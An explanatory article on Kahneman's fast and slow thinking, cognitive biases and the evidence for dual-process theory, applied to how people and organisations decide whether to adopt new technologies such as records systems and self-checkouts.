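# Fast and slow thinking, cognitive biases and overconfidence in decisions to adopt new technology

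## What are fast and slow thinking, heuristics and biases?

A hospital buying a records system, a farmer trying a new seed and a firm licensing an AI assistant all have to forecast what the technology will cost, how long it will take to get working, what good it will do and how many others will take it up. Many forecasts about new technologies turn out wrong. Buyers expect too much of some technologies and turn down others that would have served them well. One well-known explanation comes from the psychology of judgement, above all from the work of Daniel Kahneman (1934–2024), who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2002.

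Fast thinking is quick, automatic judgement that takes little effort. Slow thinking is deliberate, effortful reasoning that draws on working memory, the small store in which people hold information while they use it. Kahneman, in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), calls them System 1 and System 2; other psychologists call them Type 1 and Type 2. Seeing that a face is angry takes only fast thinking, but multiplying 17 by 24 takes slow thinking because most people have to recall the method, work through the steps and keep track of the intermediate results.

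People often answer hard questions using a heuristic, a simple rule or mental shortcut that requires limited information or effort. Heuristics work well much of the time, but they can also produce bias, which is error that leans in one direction on average, measured against a stated standard.

### How a quick answer becomes a judgement

In Kahneman's account, both modes run whenever a person is awake, but slow thinking normally uses only a fraction of its capacity. Impressions, intuitions and feelings keep arising without effort. Kahneman writes in *Of 2 Minds*, the extract from the book's first chapter that *Scientific American* printed, that people usually accept them with little or no change, so impressions become beliefs and impulses become actions. People think harder when no answer comes to mind, when something surprising happens, or when they notice they are about to make a mistake.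 This is efficient because quick reactions to familiar situations are mostly right, and nobody could get through a day while questioning every one.

In his Nobel lecture, *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, Kahneman (2002) counts an error of intuitive judgement as two failures: a wrong answer came to mind, and the person did not catch it. People are worse at checking their intuitive answers when they are under time pressure, doing a second task or, more surprisingly, in a good mood.

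The standard illustration is a puzzle by the psychologist Shane Frederick. Someone pays $1.10 for a bat and a ball, and the bat is $1 dearer than the ball. What is the price of the ball? Nearly everyone first thinks of 10 cents, because $1.10 splits naturally into $1 and 10 cents, the puzzle mentions $1, and 10 cents is about the right size for the answer. But if the ball costs 10 cents, the bat costs $1.10 and the pair costs $1.20. If the ball costs *x*, the bat costs *x* + $1.00, so 2*x* + $1.00 = $1.10. The ball therefore costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05.

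Frederick found that 47 of 93 students at Princeton and 164 of 293 at the University of Michigan gave a wrong answer. The students could easily have done the arithmetic, and Kahneman concludes that people check their intuitions only lightly. But a lack of checking cannot fully explain the errors, because in later experiments many people kept their first answer even after researchers showed them simple arithmetic that contradicted it.

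Slow thinking can also go wrong. People who notice a problem with their first answer usually adjust it too little. Some of the rules they apply deliberately are false. They may also put their effort into defending the quick answer. In Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Excerpts from Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2016), Kahneman imagines someone who is optimistic about a project because its leader reminds them of a beloved sister. Asked to explain their optimism, this person will look for presentable reasons, find some and believe them. A long and careful business case for a new system could come about in the same way, so the amount of analysis behind a decision does not show what led to it.

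Some quick answers come from experience rather than guesswork. Kahneman retells a story from the psychologist Gary Klein about a fire commander who ordered a crew out of a burning house without knowing why, moments before the floor collapsed. The fire had been oddly quiet and the commander's ears unusually hot, because the heart of the fire was in the basement below. Long practice had enabled the commander to recognise the danger. This kind of intuition depends on having met many similar situations, and someone judging an unfamiliar technology may have met few or none.

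Kahneman writes about the two systems as if they were characters. He defends this as shorthand, "a description, not an explanation". Psychologists still dispute whether two distinct kinds of thinking exist.

### Answering an easier question

Kahneman once asked the chief investment officer of a large financial firm why he had just put tens of millions of dollars into Ford shares. The officer said he had been impressed by the cars at a motor show. An economist would have asked whether the shares were underpriced. The officer had apparently not considered that and had instead answered an easier question, whether he liked Ford cars.

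Kahneman and Frederick (2002), in *Representativeness Revisited*, named this process attribute substitution, in which a person answers an easier question in place of a hard one without noticing the switch. The person means to judge a "target attribute", here the value of the shares, but instead judges a related "heuristic attribute" that comes to mind more easily, here the appeal of the cars. The person still understands the original question and will usually correct or drop the answer after noticing the switch.

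Kahneman and his closest collaborator, Amos Tversky, tested the idea with a sketch of a fictitious graduate student, Tom W., as orderly, a little dull and not much interested in people. One group ranked nine fields of study by how closely Tom resembled a typical student in each. A second group estimated how many students each field had, to give the base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs in a whole class of similar cases. A third group, graduate students in psychology, ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be studying them. The researchers told this group that the sketch came from unreliable tests taken at high school. With evidence that poor, the likelihood rankings should have followed the base rates. The researchers had written the sketch to fit the smaller fields, so resemblance and estimated field size were negatively correlated, at −0.65. But the likelihood rankings matched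 the resemblance rankings almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.97.

The figure compares group averages, so it does not show that every participant made the switch. Participants might also have taken "likely" to mean "similar". Kahneman thinks this is improbable for educated people, who know the difference.

A related habit is to judge only from the information at hand. LitCharts' study guide to *Thinking, Fast and Slow* quotes Kahneman's phrase for this from the seventh chapter: "what we see is all there is". People build the best account they can from whatever comes to mind and seldom ask what is missing. Frederick asked American students how many murders occur in Michigan in a year. The students knew that Detroit, a high-crime city, is in Michigan, but most did not think of it, and those who did gave higher estimates. With a new technology, the missing facts are often ones the buyer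 never knew, such as the projects that other organisations abandoned.

### Two lines of research

Research on heuristics and biases began in 1969, when Kahneman invited Tversky to speak to his seminar at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. Tversky described work on whether people have a natural feel for statistics. The evidence so far suggested a qualified yes, but after debate the seminar settled on a qualified no. The two then surveyed experts at a meeting of mathematical psychologists, some of whom had written statistics textbooks. Even these experts greatly overestimated the chance that a small repeat experiment would confirm an earlier result.

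In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, an article in *Science*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) brought together the next few years of work and described three heuristics: judging probability by resemblance, judging frequency by how easily examples come to mind, and adjusting from a starting number. Social scientists at the time mostly blamed emotion when people departed from reason. Tversky and Kahneman argued that these errors came from ordinary thinking, and pointed out that several had persisted even when participants earned rewards for correct answers. Kahneman later gave feeling a much larger role, and in his lecture he ranked liking and disliking among the most general heuristics.

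Kahneman took the distinction between two kinds of thinking from earlier research. In the 1970s the British psychologists Peter Wason and Jonathan Evans were studying how people solve logic puzzles, and saw that the reasons people gave for their choices often did not match what seemed to drive them. In a survey of the terminology, *Old Wine in a New Bottle* (Güss and Powell, 2026) quotes an early formulation in which Type 1 processes are mostly inaccessible to introspection, while Type 2 processes are conscious, so people can report them as their reasons. Researchers in other fields drew similar distinctions independently. Evans (2008) lists some of the resulting pairs of names, including automatic and controlled, experiential and rational, and associative and rule-based. The labels System 1 and System 2, which Kahneman borrowed, come from *Individual differences in reasoning* (Stanovich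 and West, 2000).

Güss and Powell used a language model to score how close definitions of these terms are in meaning. Average similarity, out of a maximum of 1, was 0.87 among the terms for fast thinking and 0.83 among those for slow thinking. They conclude that the terms within each group describe much the same thing. However, they compared their own paraphrases, and similar descriptions can still refer to different mental processes.

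Kahneman and Frederick joined the two lines of research in 2002. In their account, attribute substitution is typical of fast thinking, and people need slow thinking to notice and correct it. Evans and Stanovich (2013) hold a closely related view, in which rapid processes produce a default response unless higher-order reasoning intervenes. They define that reasoning by its support for hypothetical thinking and its heavy use of working memory, rather than by its speed.

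### When an error counts as a bias

Tversky and Kahneman use judgments of distance to show how a heuristic can lead to bias. The more sharply people see an object, the nearer it looks. This rule is reasonable because, in any one scene, distant objects do look more blurred. But people who rely on it overestimate distances on hazy days and underestimate them on clear days. The same heuristic can therefore produce opposite biases, so predicting the direction of the error requires knowing the conditions as well as the heuristic.

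Calling a judgement biased also requires a right answer to compare it with, which the tape measure provides in the example. The biases in the 1974 article are departures either from known facts or from the rules of probability, and critics have especially attacked the second kind. Stanovich, in a book on individual differences in reasoning, reviews their main objections: that the errors are momentary slips, that the tasks require more computation than people can manage, that participants understood the tasks differently, and that experimenters applied the wrong standard.

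The objection about slips can be tested statistically. If all mistakes were random, people who did badly on one kind of reasoning problem would do no worse than others on the next. Hitchcock (2000), reviewing Stanovich's work, reports modest but reliable correlations between scores on four kinds of test, for every pair except one. So some of the mistakes must have a lasting cause, although the result does not settle whether the answers were judged by the right standards.

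A single bad outcome is poor evidence of bias. Suppose a manager gives a new payroll system an 80% chance of running by June, and it isn't running by then. The forecast may still have been excellent, since events with an 80% chance do not happen one time in five. But if the manager has made 50 such forecasts and only 25 came true, when about 40 should have, that is evidence that the manager's method leans towards optimism. Good outcomes need the same caution, because a reckless forecast sometimes comes true. Tversky and Kahneman observe that people could discover their own errors by keeping a tally of this kind, but that they do not naturally group their predictions by how confident they were. An organisation that replaces its main computer system once a decade will have very few such forecasts to tally.

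A record of inaccurate forecasts doesn't by itself show bias, because forecasts can also vary widely without being consistently too high or too low. Two equally informed managers may give quite different estimates for the same system, and so may one manager on two different days. Psychologists call this variation noise. Sundh, Millroth and colleagues (2025) report in *Enriching Psychological Research by Exploring the Source and Nature of Noise* that one long tradition of research found that noise usually limits the quality of human judgement more than bias does.

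### The parts of an adoption decision

Deciding whether to adopt a technology involves four forecasts (cost, time, benefit and spread among other users) and a choice. For example, a small veterinary practice books appointments by phone and writes them in a paper diary, and its owner has just watched a demonstration of an online booking system. The table lists each question the owner needs to answer, an easier question the owner might answer instead, and the standard for judging the answer later.

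| Part | Hard question | Easier question | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | What will the practice have spent after three years, including staff time? | Is the monthly fee low? | Bills and staff hours over three years |
| Time | When will the staff stop using the paper diary? | Can I picture the steps? | The date of the last diary entry |
| Benefit | How many hours of phone work will the system save each week? | Did the demonstration impress me? | Phone hours before and after the switch |
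| Spread | What share of pet owners will book online in two years? | Do people I know book online? | Share of online bookings after two years |
| Choice | Is this system better than a rival product, a later purchase or the diary? | Do I like it? | The owner's aims and what the owner could have known at the time |

The easier questions are reasonable because a low fee does go with a low total cost, and an impressive demonstration is some evidence of a useful product. They mislead when the link is weak. The fee, for example, doesn't cover the weeks when staff run the diary and the new system side by side. When estimating time, the owner may picture each step going well and overlook how the risks add up. Using the figures from an example in Tversky and Kahneman, seven independent steps that each have a 90% chance of success have only a 48% chance of all succeeding. They name the development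 of a new product as a case where overlooking this leads to too much optimism.

The same shortcuts can also lead people to reject a technology. An owner who has just heard that a neighbouring practice lost a week of appointments to a software fault may answer every question in the table pessimistically because of that one story.

The parts also depend on one another. If few pet owners book online, the phone keeps ringing and the benefit shrinks, so an error in forecasting spread also causes an error in forecasting benefit. Feelings can link the forecasts even more closely. Kahneman cites work by the psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues in which liking or disliking a technology stands in for judging its costs and benefits. A business owner who likes the system may, because of that feeling, expect it to be cheap, quick to install, useful and popular. In that case the forecasts follow from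 the choice, and a more accurate cost estimate might do little to change the owner's mind.

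## Does the evidence support two kinds of thinking?

Kahneman's account of fast and slow thinking combines four claims, each of which could be true or false independently of the others. The first is that people have two distinct types of mental process. The second is that the features of each type go together, so that a quick process is also automatic and effortless. The third is that people need slow thinking to reach the right answer when a tempting wrong one comes to mind. The fourth is that some mechanism determines when they switch from fast to slow thinking. Experiments have weakened the third claim the most. Psychologists still disagree about whether there are two types.

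### Do the features go together?

Descriptions of the two types usually list many features besides speed and effort. Glöckner and Jekel (2026) give a typical list in *Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes*: fast thinking can handle many pieces of information at once but is prone to bias, while slow thinking takes one step at a time and is more likely to follow the rules of logic.

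David Melnikoff and John Bargh object in *The Mythical Number Two* (2018) that these features do not reliably occur together. An experienced typist, for example, means to write a particular word but finds the keys without thinking about them, so the typing is intentional in one respect and automatic in another. If the features combine in many ways, sorting all thinking into two kinds hides most of the combinations.

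Evans and Stanovich accept that some of these criticisms have merit. They reply that the critics attack a whole class of theories rather than any particular one, and that experiments, ability tests and brain studies all support the distinction. They define slow thinking by its use of working memory, and treat speed, consciousness and correctness as features that often, but not always, accompany the two types. A fast process that is conscious therefore doesn't contradict their theory.

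This reply preserves the distinction in a weaker form. Critics can still object, because people can use working memory a little or a lot, so the difference between fast and slow thinking might be one of degree.

### Could one process do both jobs?

Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer (2011) argue that quick and careful judgements both follow rules, and that the same rule can produce either. A buyer might apply the rule "choose the best-known supplier" in a second or after an hour's thought. On this view, psychologists should ask how people select a rule. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer suggest that the task and the person's memory limit which rules are available. The person then chooses among them according to how much thought they can give and how well each rule seems to suit the task.

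Forst and Glöckner (2026), in *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, tested a single-process account with 128 people. Each participant made 60 choices between two stocks. For each stock, they saw good or bad predictions from four experts and how often each had been right before. The researchers told 67 participants to decide spontaneously and as quickly as possible, and 61 to take their time and reflect.

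The instructions worked, as the reflective group took an average of 9.2 seconds per choice, compared with 5.6 seconds for the quick group, and described their decisions as more conscious. They also chose slightly better, picking the better stock according to probability theory 91% of the time, compared with 87% for the quick group.

Forst and Glöckner then compared several models of how each person had decided, using participants' choices, decision times and confidence. Three were step-by-step strategies: follow the most accurate expert whose predictions differ between the stocks, count the good predictions, or add them up after weighting each by the expert's record. The alternative was a network model, in which all the predictions act on the two options at once until the network settles on the most consistent interpretation of the evidence. The network takes longer to settle when the evidence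 conflicts.

The mix of strategies did not differ significantly between the groups. If reflection were a separate process, more of the reflective group should have used a step-by-step strategy. The network model best fit 59% of participants, weighted adding 28%, and the two simpler strategies together 13%.

The result is only suggestive. A study of 128 people could have missed a modest shift in strategy. The network model predicted how long each choice would take better than its rivals did, but its predictions correlated only 0.25 on average with an individual's actual times. Forst and Glöckner also caution that other tasks, especially ones that people must work through in sequence, may involve different processes.

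Glöckner and Jekel studied whether people who tend to reflect without being prompted make decisions differently. They analysed 61,604 choices of the same kind by 249 people who had also taken a seven-question test of cognitive reflection, made up of puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, like the bat and the ball. People with higher scores made better choices (a correlation of 0.32), but they were no slower (−0.03) and no more confident (0.03). The network model predicted 84% of choices by people who solved no puzzles and 91% by those who solved all seven, although only seven people solved none.

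High scorers therefore seem to have used the same process more consistently, rather than a different one. Part of their advantage may be intelligence, which correlated 0.62 with the reflection score. After Glöckner and Jekel allowed for intelligence, age and sex, the link between reflection and good choices shrank by more than half and was no longer statistically significant. People who took longer on average also chose better, with a correlation of 0.40, but that benefit was largely separate from the benefit of a high reflection score.

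### Do people need slow thinking to get the right answer?

Kahneman thought it "safe to assume" that people who solve the bat-and-ball problem first had the wrong intuition and then resisted it. Bessis, who quotes the passage in *Thinking fast, slow, and super slow*, objects that this rules out people like himself, who see the right answer at once.

Older experiments seemed to support Kahneman's account. People who gave correct answers took longer and scored higher on tests of ability, and people under time pressure made more mistakes. But these results don't show that anyone thought of the wrong answer first and then corrected it. Someone who answers correctly after 20 seconds may never have considered the wrong answer.

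Two-response experiments test directly whether people correct their first answer. Participants give the first answer that comes to mind, then see the problem again and take as long as they like to give a second answer. Bago and De Neys (2017) ran four versions in *Fast logic?*. In one, they only asked for a quick first answer. In the other three, they set a strict deadline, gave participants a second mental task to occupy working memory, or did both.

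One type of problem set a stereotype against a base rate. At an event with 1,000 people, nearly all of them IT technicians and five of them boxers, is a person described as strong more likely to be a technician or a boxer? The other type asked whether a conclusion followed logically from two statements. Bago and De Neys found that people often gave the correct answer first, quickly and with high confidence. More than half of the correct final answers had been correct the first time, and the results hardly changed when the researchers made it harder to deliberate. These findings count against the idea that people need slow thinking to escape the tempting answer, because in that case those who end up correct should have started out wrong.

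*The Smart System 1* (Bago and De Neys, 2019) reported seven studies of the bat-and-ball problem that also challenge the idea of correction. But Andrew Meyer and Shane Frederick, who devised the problem, remain unconvinced that most correct answers to it are intuitive, according to a summary by Byrd. They also point out that people often know exactly how they reached 10 cents, by subtracting $1.00 from $1.10. The standard example of a fast error is therefore not clearly unconscious.

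Fast thinking is still unreliable despite these findings. Many people give the tempting wrong answer both times. People seldom change their first answer when they get the chance, so few correct a bad intuition by thinking again. The experiments also show that people who reason well often have good intuitions.

In *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, De Neys (2023) uses "exclusivity" to name the faulty assumption that only slow thinking can produce certain answers. As further evidence against it, he cites a large study by Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2020), who limited people's ability to deliberate on a wide range of problems that commonly produce bias. Accuracy fell from 62% to 52%, so slow thinking helped, but people still got about half the answers right without much of it.

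De Neys concedes that nobody can prove exclusivity false. A critic can always say that participants managed a little slow thinking, however tight the deadline, because the theory does not specify how short a time or how much mental load would prevent it. This weakness affects the older experiments as much as the newer ones.

### Are the quick correct answers really logical?

Someone can give a logically correct answer without using logic. For example, the argument "If John is hungry, then he has eaten too little; John is hungry; so he has eaten too little" is valid, but its conclusion also repeats the wording of its first statement. Swapping the last two parts gives "If John is hungry, then he has eaten too little; John has eaten too little; so he is hungry." This argument is invalid, because John could have eaten too little without being hungry, but its wording matches just as well. A person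 who accepts arguments because their wording matches will be right about the first and wrong about the second.

Ghasemi, Handley and Stephens (2025), in *Logical intuitions or matching heuristics?*, used pairs like this in experiments with 202 and 130 students. The students judged whether a conclusion followed logically on some trials, and only whether it was believable on others. Earlier researchers had found that people rate logically valid conclusions as more believable, and took this as a sign that people sense logic automatically.

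In the first experiment, before any training in logic, matching made students much more likely to call a conclusion believable, whether or not the argument was valid. The gap between matching and non-matching arguments was 48 percentage points when the matching ones were valid and 46 when they were fallacies. The second experiment used simpler arguments and more thorough training. The training reduced the effect of matching on fallacies from 93 points to 21 when students judged logic, but did not reliably change it when they judged believability. The students had learned the rule, but they still judged believability mostly by matching.

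Kosourikhina and Handley (2025), in *Conflict detection with invalid inferences*, found a similar result using arguments made of nonsense words, which students could not judge by their prior beliefs. Given seven seconds for each argument, students accepted 73% of the valid conclusions and 66% of the invalid ones, a difference that was not quite statistically significant.

The same experiment casts doubt on another kind of evidence for logical intuition. In many studies, people who give a wrong answer are slower and less confident when belief and logic conflict, and De Neys takes this as a sign that they have also registered the right answer. But Kosourikhina and Handley found that on invalid arguments, students were more confident when belief and logic supposedly conflicted (72 out of 100, against 66 when they agreed). This makes sense if the students felt that the invalid conclusions followed,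 because then only the unbelievable conclusions would have caused them conflict.

Probabilities may be different. In *Exploring Logical Intuition in Base-Rate Problems Using the Instructional Manipulation Paradigm*, Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2025) gave 45 people problems like the one about the boxers. On each trial, participants were told whether to go by the statistics or by their beliefs. They gave the instructed answer an average probability of 83% when the stereotype and the base rate agreed, and 61% when they disagreed. Disagreement lowered the average by about as much under either instruction, so the base rate influenced people even when they were supposed to ignore it. In a second experiment with 41 people and less extreme numbers, such as 700 against 300, the averages were 67% and 57%.

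Zhu and colleagues conclude that people process base rates intuitively. However, their participants had time for some deliberate thought because they had no deadline. In the first experiment, they saw the numbers for two seconds and then took another six to eight seconds on average to answer.

Ghasemi and colleagues also found evidence against a single process. If one underlying quantity, such as how strong an argument seems, produced both kinds of judgement, then a change that raised one should never lower the other. The results of both experiments contradicted this prediction. The study therefore counts against logical intuition and in favour of more than one process, but it does not show that these processes are the fast and slow thinking Kahneman describes.

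### What makes people stop and think?

In the usual version of the theory, slow thinking monitors fast thinking and intervenes when the two disagree. De Neys points out that this is circular, because a person must already have worked out the considered answer to notice that the quick one conflicts with it.

He finds similar problems in the alternatives. If a low-effort form of slow thinking can spot the conflict, then the right answer did not need much effort. A third system that compares the other two still has to wait for slow thinking to finish. If both types always run together, people waste effort on easy questions. And if people never switch by themselves, the theory explains why some get the answer wrong but not why others get it right.

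De Neys proposes that the conflict arises within fast thinking. A problem can bring several intuitions to mind, each with a strength between 0 and 1 that depends largely on practice. With two intuitions of strengths *I*₁ and *I*₂, the person's uncertainty is

*U* = 1 − |*I*₁ − *I*₂|

When *U* rises above a threshold, the person starts to deliberate. Deliberation then strengthens or weakens the intuitions, and it stops when *U* falls below the threshold again.

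Suppose a manager likes a new scheduling system after a demonstration but also remembers a similar system that failed. If the liking has a strength of 0.9 and the memory 0.3, uncertainty is 0.4. If the strengths are 0.7 and 0.6, uncertainty is 0.9. With a threshold of 0.8, the manager would think further only in the second case. If the manager had a liking of 0.9 and no such memory, uncertainty would be 0.1 and the manager would feel little need to check.

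The proposal avoids the circular reasoning and explains why people can sense that something is wrong and still give the tempting answer. But it is a rough outline, and unless researchers can measure the strengths and the threshold separately from the behaviour they want to explain, they can choose values afterwards to fit almost any result.

In *Conflict paradigms cannot reveal competence*, Feiman raises a more basic objection, which applies to De Neys as well as to the theories De Neys criticises. Most of this research uses problems built to tempt people into error. Feiman compares this to studying how people walk by chaining weights to their ankles. The psychologist Jean Piaget showed children two equal rows of coins, spread one row out, and found that children as old as six then said the numbers differed. He concluded that they could not reason about number. Later researchers removed the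 misleading cue and found that much younger children understood far more than he had thought. Experiments with trick problems can show how one thought interferes with another, but they are a poor guide to how well people reason about problems that are difficult but not misleading.

### The priming studies

One chapter of *Thinking, Fast and Slow* relies on social priming research, which has held up badly. In these experiments, a slight cue is supposed to change people's behaviour without their noticing. In the best-known experiment, students who had worked with words associated with old age then walked more slowly down a corridor. Kahneman told readers they had no choice but to accept the studies' main conclusions.

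In 2012 Stéphane Doyen and colleagues repeated the walking experiment, timed the participants with infrared sensors and found no slowing. In a second experiment, participants did walk more slowly, but only when the experimenters expected them to. Later that year Kahneman wrote an open letter urging priming researchers to check one another's results and warning of a "train wreck" in the field.

Ulrich Schimmack and colleagues examined the chapter's sources in 2017 and judged the statistical evidence in many of them weak. Kahneman replied publicly that he had placed too much faith in studies with too few participants, and that the evidence was weaker than he had believed when he wrote the chapter. He did not give up the ideas and said he would welcome larger studies. The mistake was awkward for him because his early work with Tversky had shown that even experts trust small samples too much.

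These failures undermine the claim that trivial cues strongly influence what people do. They have little bearing on the problems discussed above, in which researchers ask people for a judgement rather than secretly measuring their behaviour.

### What this means for decisions about technology

A bias can be real whichever process produces it. Suppose a company's managers forecast the cost of 50 software projects, and the projects cost 30% more on average. The forecasts are biased whether the managers guessed in seconds or worked on them for months. But explaining the error requires evidence about how they reached their figures. If they started from the suppliers' quotes, for example, giving similar managers a higher or lower quote should raise or lower their forecasts. Researchers can run that test without settling how many types of thinking exist.

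The theory matters more when someone proposes a remedy. If errors came only from unchecked first impressions, telling people to slow down would remove most of them. But in the study by Lawson and colleagues, people who were free to deliberate made only about a fifth fewer errors than those who were not, and still got 38% of the answers wrong.

Those problems also contained all the information needed to solve them. A buyer who lacks the facts about a new technology will not find them just by thinking longer.

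## Do people decide on a new technology quickly or after deliberation?

Advice to slow down can only help people who would otherwise have decided quickly. Researchers who study technology adoption have mostly assumed that people deliberate, and few of their studies were designed to test this. There is fairly good evidence that people often come to use a technology automatically, but much less is known about how they first decide to adopt it.

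### Models that assume deliberation

The best-known theory in this field is the Technology Acceptance Model. It predicts that people will intend to use a system, and then use it, if they believe it is useful and easy to use. In *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology*, Davis (1989) developed measures of the two beliefs and compared them with use. Perceived ease of use correlated 0.45 with current use in one study and 0.59 with expected future use in another. Perceived usefulness correlated more strongly in both. Davis suggests that ease of use may affect use mainly by making a system seem more useful.

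The Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology, or UTAUT, followed in 2003. According to *Integrating UTAUT and TTF models with personal innovativeness*, Venkatesh and colleagues built it from eight earlier models, including Davis's. It predicts people's intentions to use a technology from how much they expect it to help them, how much effort they expect it to take, what other people think they should do, and whether they have the support and equipment they need.

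Both models treat a decision as the result of a set of beliefs. Ferratt, Prasad and Dunne (2018), in *Fast and Slow Processes Underlying Theories of Information Technology Use*, conclude that most such research has been about slow thinking. They add that people short of time and attention probably consider only a few of the beliefs in these models, and may be swayed by something less relevant that stands out.

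### Arguments, cues and predispositions

The elaboration likelihood model, which comes from research on persuasion, allows for both fast and slow thinking. People take the central route, thinking through the arguments in a message ("elaboration"), when the subject matters to them and they know enough to judge it. Otherwise they take the peripheral route and rely on cues, such as the standing of the person making the case. Suppose a hospital emails its staff the case for a new records system, signed by the chief surgeon. A nurse who will use the system every day would probably read the arguments, while a porter who will rarely open it might only notice the signature.

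Bhattacherjee and Sanford (2006), in *Influence Processes for Information Technology Acceptance*, tested the model by surveying users of a document management system at a government agency in eastern Europe. They used the quality of the arguments for the system to represent the central route and the credibility of the arguments' source to represent the peripheral route, and related both to how useful people thought the system was and to their attitude towards it. According to the summary by Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and Pääsky (2018) in *How to Check Out?*, employees' motivation and expertise determined which route they took.

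However, Bhattacherjee and Sanford inferred the two routes from patterns in the survey answers and did not observe them directly. Employees may have rated the arguments as strong because they already liked the system. Randomly assigning employees to receive stronger or weaker arguments would avoid this problem.

Watts (2015), in *Application of Dual-process Theory to Information Systems*, reviews 26 studies based on this model or a closely related one. The studies include laboratory experiments, field experiments and surveys, on subjects ranging from software training to phishing emails. Watts warns that some of them departed from the theory they were meant to apply. Li (2020), in *Dual Processes in the Adoption of Information Technology*, says that contradictory findings are one obstacle to combining dual-process theory with theories of adoption.

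Khatri, Samuel and Dennis (2018), in *System 1 and System 2 cognition in the decision to adopt*, connect the two kinds of thinking with UTAUT, with people's predispositions towards technology, and with beliefs that enable or inhibit adoption. An inhibiting belief is a reason not to adopt, rather than just the lack of a reason to adopt. The nurse might think the records system is useful but still fear that it will expose patients' data.

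Technology readiness is a common measure of predisposition. *Technology readiness* (Blut and Wang, 2019) pooled 193 samples covering 69,263 people. The original index has four parts: innovativeness, optimism (here, a favourable view of technology in general), insecurity and discomfort. A readiness score describes a lasting attitude, which could affect fast or slow thinking. Someone who distrusts new technology might reject a system at once or spend a week reading about its faults. Low readiness would predict rejection in both cases, so a correlation between readiness and adoption cannot show how the person decided.

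### From first use to habit

Ferratt and colleagues offer a theory of how the balance between fast and slow thinking changes as people learn to use a system. They start from a standard statistical model:

use = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × intention + *b*₂ × past use + *b*₃ × intention × past use

In this model, a one-point rise in intention changes use by *b*₁ + *b*₃ × past use. Earlier research found that *b*₃ was negative, meaning that intention affects use less as people gain experience. For example, if *b*₁ is 0.6 and *b*₃ is −0.1, a one-point rise in intention increases use by 0.6 for a beginner, 0.2 for someone with a past-use score of 4, and 0 for someone with a score of 6.

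Ferratt and colleagues argue that conscious and automatic use operate together and that people move gradually from the first to the second, rather than switching, as some researchers had concluded. Fast thinking always produces a default response, either to use the system or not. Slow thinking then confirms or overrides that response if the pressure to intervene exceeds a threshold. The pressure depends on the instructions people have received, their confidence in the default, and how much time and working memory they can spare.

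The main example is a sales assistant who enters customers' orders on a computer without thinking about it. When checking stock, the assistant uses only the system's basic functions, although the advanced ones would save time. The assistant is busy and confident in the familiar method, so does not switch to slow thinking. Better training might not help if the assistant never stops to consider using it.

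This theory does not specify when slow thinking intervenes, a question Ferratt and colleagues call the "cognitive control problem". They list factors that matter but do not say how to combine them or where the threshold lies, and they present no data of their own. Their proposal therefore has the same weakness as De Neys's threshold for deliberation.

Ferratt and colleagues' account also seems to conflict with the elaboration likelihood model about beginners. In their account, people deliberate most about an unfamiliar system because they have little confidence in their first response. The elaboration likelihood model predicts that people who lack expertise will rely on cues. Both could be right if beginners think hard but have only cues to think about, such as who recommended the system. But people can also be confident in a poorly grounded first response, as the investment officer who bought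 Ford shares seems to have been.

Ferratt and colleagues also advise organisations to encourage staff with brief subliminal messages, such as a picture of an employee and a boss high-fiving over the new system. This advice depends on social priming, for which the evidence is weak.

### Choosing a checkout

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues watched customers at three grocery shops in Helsinki choose between a self-checkout and a staffed till, then interviewed them straight afterwards. The 69 customers fell into four groups.

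| Type of customer | Number | Used self-checkout that day | Reported attention to the checkout area (1–7) | Common reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habitually uses staffed tills | 12 | 0 | 4.6 | Habit, human contact, protecting cashiers' jobs |
| Habitually uses self-checkouts | 11 | 11 | 1.7 | Speed, convenience |
| Decides according to the situation | 44 | 27 | 5.7 | Length of the queues, speed |
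| Drifts to the nearest checkout | 2 | 1 | Low | It was close, with no queue |

These numbers do not show how common each type is. The researchers deliberately recruited similar numbers of people from each kind of checkout, so 57% of the sample had used a self-checkout. The manager of one shop put the usual share there at 25–27%.

The method also partly explains the gap in attention between habitual and situational users of self-checkouts. The researchers sorted these customers mainly by whether they said they had looked around the checkout area, so the habitual group was bound to report less attention. They acknowledge that their way of identifying the two kinds of thinking was "somewhat crude". Some customers who looked at the queues may also have been following an automatic rule, such as joining the shortest one.

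A habit can also start with deliberation. Some customers went straight to a staffed till because they worried about cashiers' jobs, and they may have formed that opinion after much thought. One former regular user of self-checkouts had gone back to staffed tills after having a baby, because the machines were awkward to use with a pushchair.

The study by Rinta-Kahila and colleagues provides little evidence about first-time adoption, since 84% of the customers had already tried a self-checkout. The researchers assume that the first attempt required some reflection, but they did not observe it. They cite Wang and colleagues, who found that customers kept using self-checkouts at first for rational reasons, then because of their feelings, and finally out of habit. They also cite Simon and Usunier, who found that people inclined towards analysis preferred self-service to staff when the service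 was complex, but that thinking style made no significant difference for very simple services. Someone's behaviour at a checkout may therefore be a poor guide to how they would choose an accounting system.

Habit is also linked to the use of other technologies. *Drivers of digital transformation adoption*, a meta-analysis, found that use correlated 0.536 with intention and 0.472 with habit. Taken separately, intention accounts for about 29% of the variation in use and habit for about 22%. These shares overlap because people often intend to keep using technology they already use.

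### What questionnaires can show

Most of the evidence on technology acceptance consists of people's answers about their beliefs and intentions, which cannot reveal automatic processes that people do not notice. Suppose one office manager takes an immediate liking to a scheduling app, while another chooses it after comparing five products. A week later, both give it 6 out of 7 for usefulness and for their intention to use it, so their scores do not show that they decided differently. The first manager's liking for the app may have produced both scores, in which case the belief that it was useful did not cause the intention to use it.

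It also matters whether people are asked before or after they adopt a technology. Karahanna, Straub and Chervany (1999) pointed out that few studies had distinguished people's beliefs before adoption from their beliefs afterwards. People who have used a system for a year may judge it useful because of what they have since learned, so their judgement is weak evidence of why they first chose it.

*Empirical Evaluation of the Revised Technology Acceptance Model* measured how much people actually used an email system instead of relying on their own reports. Records of actual use can show whether people's intentions predict their behaviour, but not how they formed those intentions.

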